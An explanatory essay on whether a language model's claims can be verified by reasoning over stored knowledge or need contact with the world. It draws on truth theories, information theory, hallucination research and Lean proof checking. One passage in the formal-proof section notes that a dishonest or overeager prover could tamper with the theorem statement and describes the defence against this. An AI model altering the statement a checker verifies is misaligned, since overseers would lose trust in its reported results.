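# Can a language model's statements be verified from knowledge alone, and what does checking them against the world require?

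## Truth, knowledge and verification: the terms of the question

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them about medicine, law, history and yesterday's news. An answer usually contains several claims, each a single statement that is true or false and can be checked on its own. Some of the claims are false, and they read as smoothly as the rest. To verify a claim is to find a reason to count it as true or false, beyond the fact that the model produced it.

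A knowledge-only check uses reasoning and what an agent already holds, such as a model's trained weights or a person's memory and beliefs, without any new observation or document. The result of a world check depends on the present state of the thing the claim is about, as when someone reads a gauge, runs a test or waits for an outcome. A check against documents falls between the two, because a document gives the agent new input but can be wrong or out of date. Philosophers have long asked how much an agent can establish about the world by knowledge-only checks, and the question now has practical importance because of language models.

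### How a language model produces a claim

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how a language model is trained. Developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the vectors so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure compares this prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's parameters (its weights) to make that token more probable in that context and the others less probable. In the notation of *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026), the finished model maps an input text $x$ to a distribution $P(\tau \mid x)$ over possible next tokens $\tau$. The model produces an answer by repeating this step, one token at a time.

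Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, works through the arithmetic of a toy model with five words and a padding symbol. The model receives "The quick brown". One component links "brown" to "fox" with strength 3.0, and another links "brown" to "dog" with strength 1.2. Each gives "brown" an attention weight of 0.5, so they add 1.5 to the score of "fox" and 0.6 to the score of "dog". A further component shifts these to 1.305 and 0.525, and a standard formula (softmax) converts all six scores into probabilities. "Fox" is the most probable continuation at 31.6 per cent, compared with 26.5 for "brown" and 14.5 for "dog". It is also the right one, but as Karpowicz remarks, nothing in the calculation determines whether the output is supported by evidence or true. A model with a hundred billion parameters that completes "Elizabeth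 I died in" with "1603" does much more arithmetic of the same general kind. Developers usually train such models further on human ratings of their answers, which changes the probabilities but not the procedure for calculating them.

Documents and tool results enter through the input $x$. A search system can add retrieved pages to the text that the model continues, and a calculator or a sensor can return its result as more input, without changing the weights. A claim may therefore rest on stored knowledge alone or also on a reading that arrived seconds ago, and the answer may be worded the same way in both cases.

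### What "true" means

The correspondence theory holds that a claim is true when things are as it describes them, which is also what most people would say if asked. Russell's version from 1912, which *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as canonical, is that a belief is true "when there is a corresponding fact" and false when there is none. An older version, which goes back to Plato, uses objects instead of facts and involves two relations. In "Theaetetus sits", the name has to pick out a person, and that person has to be in the state that the verb ascribes. If he is standing, the sentence is false, even though the man and the state of sitting both exist. The object version fits only sentences with a subject and a predicate, which is one reason philosophers later turned to facts. It is still useful for thinking about verification because it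 separates the error of checking the wrong object from the error of misjudging the right object's state.

According to the coherence theory of truth, a claim is true if and only if it coheres with some specified set of claims. *The Coherence Theory of Truth* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that coherence must be more than consistency, because two claims that contradict each other can each be consistent with the set, and both would then be true. Defenders therefore require that the set entail the claim, or that the claim and the set support and explain each other. They also disagree about which set to use. Some choose the largest consistent set of things that people now believe, others choose what people would believe at the limit of inquiry, and some idealists choose the beliefs of an omniscient being.

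In 1907 Russell objected to the coherence theory of truth on the grounds that the claim that Jane Austen was hanged for murder coheres with some set of propositions, just as the claim that she died in her bed coheres with another. Coherentists reply that nobody believes the set that includes the hanging. That seems a fair answer to Russell, but in 1989 Ralph Walker asked whether it is a fact that people believe one set and not the other, or only one more belief. A second difficulty concerns truths that nobody can ever establish. Either Austen wrote exactly ten sentences on 17 November 1807 or she did not, and no set of human beliefs will ever settle which. Correspondence theorists say that the claim is true or false regardless. Most coherence theorists have to deny this, and they object that the example begs the question.

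Deflationists think both camps are looking for an underlying nature of truth that doesn't exist. On their view, "'Snow is white' is true" amounts to "snow is white", and a list of all such equivalences would say everything important about truth. *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with two truths. Caracas is the capital of Venezuela because of Venezuela's political history, and the earth revolves around the sun because of the physics of the solar system. No common explanation covers both, so deflationists see no shared nature to discover. They still find the word "true" useful for generalising. "Everything Smith says is true" endorses all of Smith's statements without repeating them, and "everything in this answer is true" does the same for a chatbot's statements.

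The choice between correspondence and deflationary theories of truth makalmost no difference to how someone checks a claim. On either view, finding out whether "the tank is more than half full" is true means finding out whether the tank is more than half full. Checking would be different under the coherence theory, which holds that a claim is true if it fits a system of beliefs. An agent with access to that system could then in principle verify any truth by reflection, and knowledge-only checks would be enough.

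According to *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, modern coherence theorists typically hold that coherence justifies a belief, but they either favour correspondence as the account of truth or take the notion of truth for granted. Brand Blanshard argued in 1939 that if truth were correspondence, coherence could not be the test of it, because a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might fail to match objective reality. Since he held that coherence is the test, he concluded that truth cannot be correspondence. Nicholas Rescher replied that this argument requires coherence to be an infallible test. A good test can still sometimes give the wrong result, just as witnesses who agree can all be mistaken. The isolation objection, that a system of beliefs may be coherent without any contact with reality, also has force only if truth is something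 other than coherence.

Research on language models sometimes uses "true" in a sense closer to the coherentist's. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad count a statement $\phi$ as true for a model when the model's internal knowledge $K$ gives it enough support, $P(\phi \mid K) \geq \zeta$ for some threshold $\zeta$, as false when its negation has enough support, and as neither when both fall short. In experiments on 16 models, they found an internal signal for "neither" that was distinct from the signals for true and false. Their definition is useful for describing what a model has stored, but they carefully distinguish this stored support from the facts. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, as anyone can check on a map, but a particular model may not label it false, since the name may not have appeared in its training data.

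### Five claims and what would make them true

Philosophers call whatever makes a claim true its truthmaker. Truthmakers differ a good deal from claim to claim, as these five show:

- 17 × 23 = 391.
- Elizabeth I of England died in 1603.
- J. Keller is the mayor of this town today.
- Karpowicz's paper reports a probability of 31.6 per cent for "fox".
- The water tank on the hill is now more than half full.

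A correct multiplication equation is true because of what the numbers are and what multiplication is, and no event could make it false. It is hard to say whether mathematical objects exist for the equation to correspond to. Pluralists about truth can avoid this question because they allow the word "true" to refer to different properties in different subjects.

Elizabeth's death in March 1603 makes the claim true whether or not any record of it survives. The claim's truth also depends on the convention for when a year begins. The English legal year then began on 25 March, so by the official dating of the time she died on 24 March 1602. A reader today will assume the modern calendar, on which the claim is true.

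Keller is the mayor because of things people did, such as voting and taking an oath, and because Keller has not since resigned or been removed. Many philosophers treat a proposition, the thing a sentence expresses, as timeless, meaning that if it is ever true, it is always true. On this view, the sentence "J. Keller is the mayor today" expresses a different proposition each day, because "today" refers to a different day. A model whose weights last changed a year ago can still reproduce the sentence exactly, but the sentence now expresses a different proposition.

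The text of the paper makes the fourth claim true. The claim would still be true if Karpowicz had made an arithmetical error and the correct figure were 29 per cent, and it would be false if the paper gave a different number, even if that number were correct. "The paper reports that $p$" and "$p$" are separate claims made true by different things, though an answer with a citation tends to present them as one. Authors also revise their papers, as Karpowicz has done, so strictly the claim needs to specify a version of the paper.

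The claim about the tank is true if the tank is now more than half full of water. Its truth doesn't depend on anyone's belief or any logbook entry. The claim may have been false an hour ago.

### True, known, supported, consistent

Evidence supports a claim if it entails the claim or makes it probable. (Some philosophers use the word more weakly, for evidence that merely raises the claim's probability.) The question "is it supported?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the evidence. Karpowicz states that a correct answer can lack support and that a supported answer can be false. The tank example illustrates all four combinations of truth and support. Suppose that the tank normally drains slowly, and that somebody asserts at noon that it is more than half full.

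| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | The log has 70 per cent at eight o'clock, and the tank is now at 65. | The log has 70 per cent at eight o'clock, but a pipe burst at nine and the tank is now at 20. |
| **Unsupported** | Nobody has a reading. A visitor guesses "more than half", and the tank is at 65. | Nobody has a reading. A visitor guesses "more than half", and the tank is at 20. |

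The log gives the same support in both cells of the top row. The cells differ in what happened at the pipe, which closer study of the log would not reveal.

"Unsupported" in the bottom row means that the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts the claim. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that writes out a model's stored knowledge as an encyclopedia and then checks it, requires its automated judge to separate such claims from refuted ones. A claim that a company began in 1850 counts as refuted if the evidence gives 1920, and as "insufficient" if the evidence does not mention the date. Without this rule, a naive judge would treat missing evidence as refutation and inflate the count of false claims.

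Knowledge is only part of what belongs in the top left cell. On the traditional analysis, set out in *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and their belief is justified. Truth alone is not enough, because a tossed coin that nobody looks at may have landed heads without anybody knowing it. True belief is not enough either, since a confident guess about the coin can be right by luck. Almost all epistemologists now accept that even the three conditions together are not enough. Around the year 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a thirsty traveller who mistakes a mirage for water, walks to the spot and happens to find water there under a rock. The same problem arises with a gauge that jammed at 70 per cent last month, on a tank that happens to be at 70 per cent now. Someone who reads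 the gauge has a true belief about the level and a reason for it, but doesn't know the level.

A person can also know something without having verified it. Most people know that five plus five is ten and have never tried to justify it. In a 1966 example by Colin Radford, a man called Albert answers "1603" to a quiz question about Queen Elizabeth's death and thinks he is guessing, although he also gets most of the other history questions right. Radford thought Albert knew the date without believing it. Others deny that he knew it, or hold that he tacitly believed it. It is also disputed whether a language model has beliefs at all, and so whether it could know anything in this sense. "Stored knowledge" is a looser term for whatever an agent holds before a check begins, including errors.

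Consistency is not in the table because it is a relation among claims. "The tank is more than half full", "the town has water for the week" and "nobody needs to start the pump" are consistent with one another, but all three may be false after the pipe bursts. When claims contradict one another, at least one must be false, but the contradiction alone doesn't show which. Coherence requires claims to support one another as well as be consistent, and these three do so fairly well.

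### Two senses of "grounding"

People who build question-answering systems often promise "grounded" answers, usually meaning answers tied to retrieved or supplied texts. Philosophers and cognitive scientists who write about the grounding of language mostly mean a connection between words and things. Coelho Mollo and Millière count five uses of the term. One, epistemic grounding, links expressions to information in a knowledge base, as in MYCIN, an early expert system that looked up medical rules to diagnose blood infections. Another, referential grounding, connects a representation to the thing it represents, such as the word "Paris" to the city. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the meaning of a model's words depends on referential grounding. Plainer names for epistemic and referential grounding are document grounding and world grounding.

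World grounding requires that words refer to things and that claims be tied to observations of those things. Theories of reference give conflicting accounts of the first requirement. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, follow the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad in describing grounding as a connection between words and sensorimotor experience. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) adds reliable channels of information from the world and participation in a community whose members give and ask for reasons. A system could meet one requirement without the other. For example, "the tank on the hill" may refer to the right tank even when the answer containing those words isn't based on a reading from it.

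Document grounding fails when the text does not support the claim attached to it. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), researchers had models back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. Among the claims that came with a genuine quotation, the share it fully supported ranged from 33.8 per cent for the weakest model to 79.0 per cent for the strongest; for most models, nearly all the cited claims had at least partial support. A claim can also be false even though a document supports it. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), researchers prompted a model to write realistic but fabricated evidence for false claims. An answer that followed such evidence faithfully would be fully grounded in the document and would repeat the false claim.

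The fourth example claim is a special case because what makes it true is a document. Someone who opens the right version of the paper and reads the number is observing that document directly. For the tank, even an honestly kept log only records the tank's state when somebody last looked, whereas a person who lifts the lid and sees the water near the brim has world grounding without any document.

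## What an agent can learn about the world without new observation

Suppose nobody can lift the lid of the tank. The operator still has the log, a memory of how fast the tank usually drains, and plenty of time to think. Two arguments, one from physics and one from probability theory, limit what the operator can work out from these. They reach nearly the same conclusion, and both apply whether the operator is a person or a program.

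### A belief needs a physical link to its object

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the argument from physics in a 2008 essay, *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*. A physical system's phase space is the set of all states it could be in. The laws of physics take each state to a later one, and by Liouville's theorem they never compress a region of phase space into a smaller region. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a system X that has eight possible states and a system Y that has four. X is known to start in state 1, but Y could start in any of its four states, so there are four possibilities for the pair. A refrigerator can bring Y into state 1 wherever Y started, but X must then end in a different state in each case. There are still four possibilities, and the uncertainty about Y has become uncertainty about X.

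Yudkowsky argues that one system cannot gain information about another without interacting with it and doing thermodynamic work. He writes, "To form accurate beliefs about something, you really do have to observe it." His example is Maxwell's demon, a being imagined by James Clerk Maxwell that watches a gate between two vessels of gas and lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other. One vessel heats up and the other cools with no outside supply of energy, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. In Yudkowsky's version, the gas can start in any of four states, and the demon's memory matches the state it is in. The demon can then put the gas into state 1 every time without breaking any physical law, because its memory still distinguishes the four starting states. Afterwards, its memory no longer corresponds to anything in the gas. If the demon could restore the match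 without interacting with the gas, it could repeat the process forever and turn warm water into ice cubes and electricity.

For verification, the interaction matters more than the work, and it can be indirect. Someone can know when tomorrow's high tide will come without having interacted with tomorrow's sea, because people have long observed the motions of the moon and the earth, and the same motions will cause the tide. The belief and the tide therefore have a common cause. A phone call from a colleague who has seen the water also counts as interaction. According to the argument, a belief with no such causal chain behind it can be right only as often as a blind guess.

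Yudkowsky also sets logical truths aside. The argument applies to an agent that already sees every consequence of what it knows, which no person or computer does.

### The data processing inequality

The argument from probability theory needs no physics. Let $W$ be the state of the world in question, $K$ an agent's stored knowledge and $V$ the agent's verdict. The world shaped $K$, and the agent computes $V$ from $K$, perhaps with some random choices along the way:

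$$W \to K \to V$$

This is a Markov chain, which means that for any given $K$, the verdict does not depend any further on $W$.

Entropy, $H(W) = -\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w)$, measures uncertainty about $W$ in bits. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and zero for a certainty. Mutual information, as Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, defines it, is

$$I(W;K) = H(W) - H(W \mid K),$$

the amount by which learning $K$ reduces uncertainty about $W$ on average. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent.

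Lecture notes from UMass prove the inequality by counting the same thing twice. The chain rule gives two ways to add up the information that $K$ and $V$ together carry about $W$:

$$I(W;K,V) = I(W;K) + I(W;V \mid K)$$
$$I(W;K,V) = I(W;V) + I(W;K \mid V)$$

The term $I(W;V \mid K)$ is what the verdict adds for someone who already has the stored knowledge. It is zero, because the agent computed the verdict from that knowledge and nothing else. Both lines have the same left-hand side, so $I(W;K) = I(W;V) + I(W;K \mid V)$. The last term cannot be negative, and therefore

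$$I(W;V) \leq I(W;K).$$

The verdict carries at most as much information about the world $W$ as the stored knowledge $K$ does. It carries as much only if it preserves all the information in $K$ about $W$.

The proof applies however sophisticated the computation is, whether $V$ comes from one pass over $K$ or from a thousand copies of a model debating for a week. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare include the companion result that adding another source to $K$ can never lower the information and may raise it. If the agent consults a web page during the check, the page becomes part of $K$, and the inequality applies to the larger $K$. The inequality concerns averages, so a particular verdict can still be right by luck.

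### A valve and a stored note

Suppose a valve is equally likely to be open or closed, and a stored note about its position is right 80 per cent of the time. Uncertainty about the valve starts at 1 bit. Reading the note reduces it to 0.72 bits, so the note carries 0.28 bits of information about the valve.

A careless reader reports the note correctly 90 per cent of the time. The report is right if both the note and the reading are right, or if both are wrong and the errors cancel:

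$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

The reader can improve on this by rereading the note. If the slips are independent, a majority of three readings is right about the valve 78.3 per cent of the time, and a majority of five 79.5 per cent. More readings bring the figure closer to 80 per cent but never above it, because no way of using the note does better. Following it is right 80 per cent of the time, reversing it 20 per cent, and ignoring it 50 per cent, and any mixture of these falls in between.

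| Basis for the verdict | Right | Information about the valve |
|---|---|---|
| One careless reading of the note | 74% | 0.17 bits |
| Majority of three careless readings | 78.3% | 0.25 bits |
| The note, read perfectly | 80% | 0.28 bits |
| A sensor on the valve | 95% | 0.71 bits |
| The sensor and the note together | 95% | 0.77 bits |

The sensor can exceed the ceiling because its reading depends on the valve's current state. In the last row, the sensor and the note are assumed to err independently. When they agree, they are right 98.7 per cent of the time, and when they disagree, the sensor is right 82.6 per cent of the time. The note therefore affects how much to trust the verdict but never changes the verdict itself.

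A knowledge-only check can thus improve an answer, sometimes by a lot. A reader who misreads the note 40 per cent of the time starts at 56 per cent accuracy and can reach 80. The room for improvement is the gap between the accuracy the agent's information allows and the accuracy of its first answer. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) builds on a similar conjecture about language models, that self-improvement comes from the gap between a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to verify solutions, and that it has a limit that can be estimated.

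A model can also improve an answer by claiming less. Karpowicz imagines a model that knows countries A and B held talks and that A wanted a trade agreement, but doesn't know the outcome. Asked how the talks ended, it might invent an agreement that cuts tariffs by 15 per cent. A second pass over the same knowledge could remove the invention and leave "the countries were negotiating, but I don't know the outcome". That answer is much better, but the model can't learn the outcome from further passes, however many it makes.

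### Predicting what nobody has seen

One objection is that scientists have made discoveries by calculation alone. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, without making any new observations of his own. Johann Galle then pointed a telescope there and found Neptune within about one degree of the predicted position.

He had decades of measurements of Uranus, and Neptune's gravity had been pulling on Uranus throughout that time. The chain from $W$ to $K$ was therefore in place, and the calculation extracted information that the measurements already contained. The case fits the inequality, but it also shows that the limit set by stored knowledge can be very high, since knowing a law lets an agent infer many unobserved things from a few observations.

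Inferring an unseen object from a physical law also requires that the law hold. Le Verrier inferred Neptune from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and later used the same kind of reasoning to infer a planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit. Vulcan does not exist, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's motion without it. Le Verrier had good reasons for both inferences, and it took observations of the sky to show that only the first was correct.

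Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, make the same point with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule "successive even numbers" implies that 10 and 12 come next, although nobody has observed them. Infinitely many other rules also produce 2, 4, 6, 8 but continue differently, so 10 and 12 are predictions that somebody still has to check.

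One experiment compared three procedures for identifying the rule behind a sequence of zeros and ones. The researchers defined 11,250 simple rules for generating such sequences and chose 48 as hidden targets. Each procedure began with the first eight bits of a target's sequence and ran for 14 rounds. In the closed procedure, the program picked a rule that fitted, generated the next bit from it and accepted that bit as evidence without checking it against the true sequence. In the second, the program received the true value at a randomly chosen position each round. In the third, it asked for the true value at the position where its leading candidate rules left it most uncertain.

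After its final round, the closed procedure predicted 53.8 per cent of 64 later bits correctly, about the same as at the start and little better than chance. Accuracy rose to 99.0 per cent with random true bits and to 100 per cent with chosen true bits. The programs identified the hidden rule exactly in 2.1, 87.5 and 100 per cent of cases respectively. All three stayed perfectly consistent with the evidence they had accepted, so consistency did not show which one was failing. The closed result follows almost directly from the design, since a rule always fits its own output. The experiment is therefore better read as an illustration than as a test, though it does measure the difference between 14 rounds of thinking and 14 observations.

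### Knowledge that an agent has not yet worked out

The more serious objection is that real agents do not see all the consequences of what they know. Suppose the note about the valve gives its position in code: open if the millionth decimal digit of π is even, and closed if it is odd. A reader who cannot calculate the digit can only guess, and is right half the time. After calculating it, the reader is right 80 per cent of the time. The reader has learned something about the valve from the calculation, without any new observation of it.

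In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that classical information theory handles such cases badly because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. On that assumption, a deterministic calculation cannot meaningfully increase information. Yet mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms, and training on synthetic data improves language models. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became superhuman by playing against itself, given only the rules of its games and no human games. The rules are short, but it would be odd to conclude that AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

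In cryptography, a pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a long string of bits. An observer who has the seed can predict every bit, but an observer with realistic computing power and no seed practically can't distinguish the string from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues therefore define epiplexity, which is roughly the amount of structure in the best compact model of the data that an observer with a given amount of computing power can use. Computation can increase epiplexity, and they hold that it creates information in this sense.

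An agent with limited computing power usually sits well below the ceiling. Thinking moves the agent closer to the ceiling but doesn't raise the ceiling itself. How far the agent can go depends on the question. The rules of chess determine which positions are won, so everything AlphaZero needed was implicit in what it started with. In the valve example, the remaining 20 per cent of errors after the reader has calculated the digit come from the note, which doesn't settle whether the valve is open, so calculating more digits of π won't remove them.

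Karpowicz draws the same distinction formally. In the paper's framework, unlimited reasoning only reveals existing information, while an agent with a limited budget can gain usable information by reasoning, going from three bits to five in one example. (The theorem assumes that two bodies of knowledge with the same consequences contain the same information, which is close to assuming the conclusion.) In a further experiment, Zenil and colleagues kept 16 observed bits fixed and let programs search through longer and longer candidate rules. The programs eventually predicted between 64 and 75 per cent of later bits, compared with 54 per cent for a small neural network trained on the same 16 bits. They gained without any new observation, but unlike the network, they started with a list of the kinds of rule to try.

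An agent can have all the information it needs and still lack the ability to use it. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that models trained on logic puzzles using their own judgement of their solutions fell short of models trained with a reliable answer key. The paper attributes the gap to the verifier, which is limited by what the base model can already do. The solution to such a puzzle follows from its wording, so the data processing inequality allows a perfect score. A better reasoner could have done without the answer key, but in the valve example it would still need the sensor.

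### The same limit for people and machines

Neither argument depends on what the agent is made of. For a language model, the chain may run from the valve to an engineer's eyes, a maintenance report, the training text, the weights and then an answer. Information about the valve can be lost at each step, and no step after the engineer's look can add any. The engineer's chain is shorter. Back in the office, she can try to remember whether the valve was open by picturing the scene, reasoning from her habits and correcting a hasty first answer, but she can't get more out of her memory than it has kept. Inborn expectations also come from contact with the world, because natural selection shaped them over generations.

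The limit on what an agent can learn without new observation depends on what that agent already knows, so it can vary widely. A model has been trained on far more text than anyone could read, so on many questions it starts with more information than any single person. When a model tells someone a fact they didn't know, that person receives new input and their own limit rises. The limit for the two of them together stays the same, because it depends on their combined knowledge. In practice, the main difference between the engineer and the chatbot is that she can go back and check the valve. A program connected to the sensor can make an equivalent check.

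### What internal signals cannot certify

The data processing inequality limits information on average. Karpowicz also makes a claim about the worst case, that factual truth lies outside the model and no internal signal can certify it. An internal signal is anything computed from the model's own workings, such as the probability it gives to an answer or how much its components agree.

The reasoning is short. For a question $q$, let $T(q)$ be the set of correct facts, and for a response $r$, let $K(r)$ be the set of facts that it asserts. Karpowicz measures the error of the response as

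$$J(r,q) = \nu\big(K(r)\,\triangle\,T(q)\big),$$

where $\triangle$ picks out the facts that are in one set but not in the other, and $\nu$ measures how much there is of them. Both inventions and omissions count. $T(q)$ is external to the model, so no statistic of the model's internal state has access to it.

Every number inside a model can be the same whether a valve is open or closed. A rule that certifies the statement "The valve is open" from those numbers alone will therefore also certify it when the valve is closed and the statement is false.

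This result requires that the truth can vary while the model stays the same. A valve's position can, but the product 17 × 23 cannot, which is why calculation and formal proof are a separate case. The result also concerns certainty in every possible case, which is a very demanding standard. Training ties a model's internal state to the world, if imperfectly, and Karpowicz accepts that internal signals can predict errors on average. Similarly, the note about the valve cannot certify its position but still gives 0.28 bits of information about it. Karpowicz also defines $T(q)$ as a set of answers that an outside authority has labelled correct, which he calls an approximation to the truth. If the labels are wrong, even a signal that matched them perfectly would not certify the facts.

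Karpowicz states this worst-case result in the abstract and in a remark. It is separate from the numbered impossibility theorems that give the paper its title, which are about how a model combines its parts. One theorem treats the parts as bidders in an auction, each with private knowledge. If they all share some relevant fact, then under the theorem's assumptions no scheme can at once make them report truthfully, keep every relevant part involved, choose the best answer and balance the account of what each part contributed. A second theorem shows a similar imbalance when parts that disagree about the actual outcome pool their probability forecasts.

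A third concerns transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It divides the model's final scores into contributions from $m$ channels and defines

$$\Gamma = \sum_{c=1}^{m}\log Z_c - \log Z,$$

where $Z_c$ is the sum of the exponentials of channel $c$'s scores over the vocabulary, and $Z$ is the same sum for the combined scores. With at least two channels and two words, $\Gamma$ is always positive. In the toy model that completes "The quick brown" with "fox", it is 5.563, although "fox" is correct. Treating two channels as one would change $\Gamma$ and leave every output probability as it was. It therefore cannot be a measure of falsehood, and Karpowicz says as much. None of these theorems shows that any particular answer is false. A separate result in the paper, on certifying that an answer stays within supplied evidence, concerns support and not truth.

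### How often training leaves errors

Researchers have also studied how many false claims to expect from a model trained on a limited body of text. According to Karpowicz, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2024 that a calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate no lower than the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. A model hallucinates when it produces fluent statements that are false or unsupported. It is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its statements are true, so that about 70 per cent of the statements to which it gives a probability of 70 per cent are true.

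Facts that appear only once in the training text are a sign that others are missing from it. If many people's birthdays appear only once, many other birthdays probably don't appear at all. Statisticians have long used the proportion of one-off observations in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. A model that produces birthdays for people who aren't in its training text will get most of them wrong.

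Kalai, Vempala and two co-authors extended the theory in 2026 by relating text generation to an apparently simpler task, classifying responses as valid or erroneous. According to Karpowicz, they showed that the statistical goals of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, lead to errors when the pattern of facts is complex, the model fits that pattern poorly, or there are too few examples.

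These results concern how often models err, which better data can change. Karpowicz cites other work finding that hallucinations can become statistically negligible with enough good training data. The worst-case result would still hold. Even a model that is wrong once in a million answers has no internal signal that guarantees that a particular answer is correct. Conversely, a model that makes many errors may have internal signals that identify most of them.

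If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, and nothing there hints at it, the model's weights carry no information about the date, and rechecking cannot supply it. The most a knowledge-only check can do is indicate whether the model has stored the date. An internal signal can give direct evidence of this, because it is a fact about the model's knowledge rather than about the person. A model that uses the signal well can decline to answer instead of inventing a date.

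## Proof and calculation: claims that knowledge alone can settle

The product 17 × 23 has only one possible value, so Karpowicz's worst-case argument about internal signals does not apply to it. Anyone can work it out as 17 × 20 + 17 × 3 = 340 + 51 = 391 without observing anything. Similarly, what a program does on an idealised machine is determined by the program's text, its input and the machine's rules. Knowledge alone can settle claims like these, and software can now check proofs that run to millions of lines.

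### How a proof checker works

A reference page from EPFL defines a formal proof as a finite sequence of sentences in a formal language, where each sentence is an axiom, an assumption or a consequence of earlier sentences by a rule of inference. A computer can check such a sequence mechanically, without understanding the subject. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq are programs built for this. The user enters a formal statement and a proposed proof. The kernel, a small program that contains the fixed rules, checks each step and accepts the proof only if every step passes.

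LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* starts with a proof that 1 + 1 = 2. The same one-line pattern works for the larger product:

`theorem product : 17 * 23 = 391 := rfl`

The statement is between the colon and the `:=`. The proof is `rfl`, which means that both sides compute to the same value. The kernel evaluates the left side, gets 391, compares it with the right side and accepts the proof. It would reject the proof if the right side were 381.

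A general claim such as "the sum of two even numbers is even" needs a proof, because it covers infinitely many cases and nobody can evaluate them all. The proof starts with any two even numbers $m$ and $n$. By the definition of "even", $m = 2a$ and $n = 2b$ for some whole numbers $a$ and $b$. Then $m + n = 2a + 2b = 2(a+b)$ by the distributive law, which is even by the same definition. The kernel checks that each step follows from the rule it cites. If someone wrote $2ab$ in place of $2(a+b)$, the check would fail at that step.

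If a checker accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms, but a rejected proof doesn't show that the statement is false. A true statement can have a bad proof, or no proof at all. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a consistent system includes basic arithmetic and a machine can list its axioms, some true statements have no proof in that system.

Axioms are asserted without proof, and a false one makes every proposition provable, as the Ethereum Foundation warns in notes on the Lean proofs for a virtual machine called SP1. A dishonest or overeager prover could also tamper with the statement being proved. For high-stakes cases, Lean's reference manual recommends that someone write the statement separately in a trusted environment. A tool then builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel and compares the statement it proves with the original.

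### Judging a proof written in prose

Ordinary mathematical proofs skip steps, often with a word like "clearly", so a language model judging one has to fill the gaps from stored knowledge. It then generates its verdict one token at a time, like any other text, and no fixed rule forces it to reject an invalid step. It may accept an invalid step because the step resembles those in good proofs. If the model that wrote the proof learned from the same text, both may treat the same mistake as valid.

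When a kernel checks a proof, the reliability of the proof's author hardly matters. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argued in a 2025 blog post that it does not matter if a model hallucinates while writing a formal proof, because the checker will reject anything invalid and the model will have to try again (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*). He added that getting an invalid proof past the checker is virtually impossible, but developers have since had to deal with a bug in Lean's kernel of the kind that can let a false statement through.

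In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Lean blog Xena, that three of the papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and that none of the three had Lean code. Three retractions are too few to estimate an error rate. But readers can easily miss a sign error, and a formal proof that depended on one would normally fail to compile.

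### What the large projects of 2026 proved

Formal proof used to be very slow. Georges Gonthier's 2005 proof of the four-colour theorem, a landmark at the time, took about 60,000 lines of Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). In September 2026 Anthropic published a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way.

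The proof of the classification of finite simple groups is even longer. Groups describe symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, and the simple ones are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which comprise several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and ended up with about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

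The agents couldn't skip any steps, so they encountered the mistakes in the published articles. Most were small, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing hypotheses, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned a supporting result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, Walter's 1986 proof relied on a claim that fails for PSL₂(49), a simple group with 58,800 elements. Axiom worked with the specialists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to prove a new theorem that closes the gap. The classification is still true, although one of the published arguments for it was invalid and had stood for 40 years.

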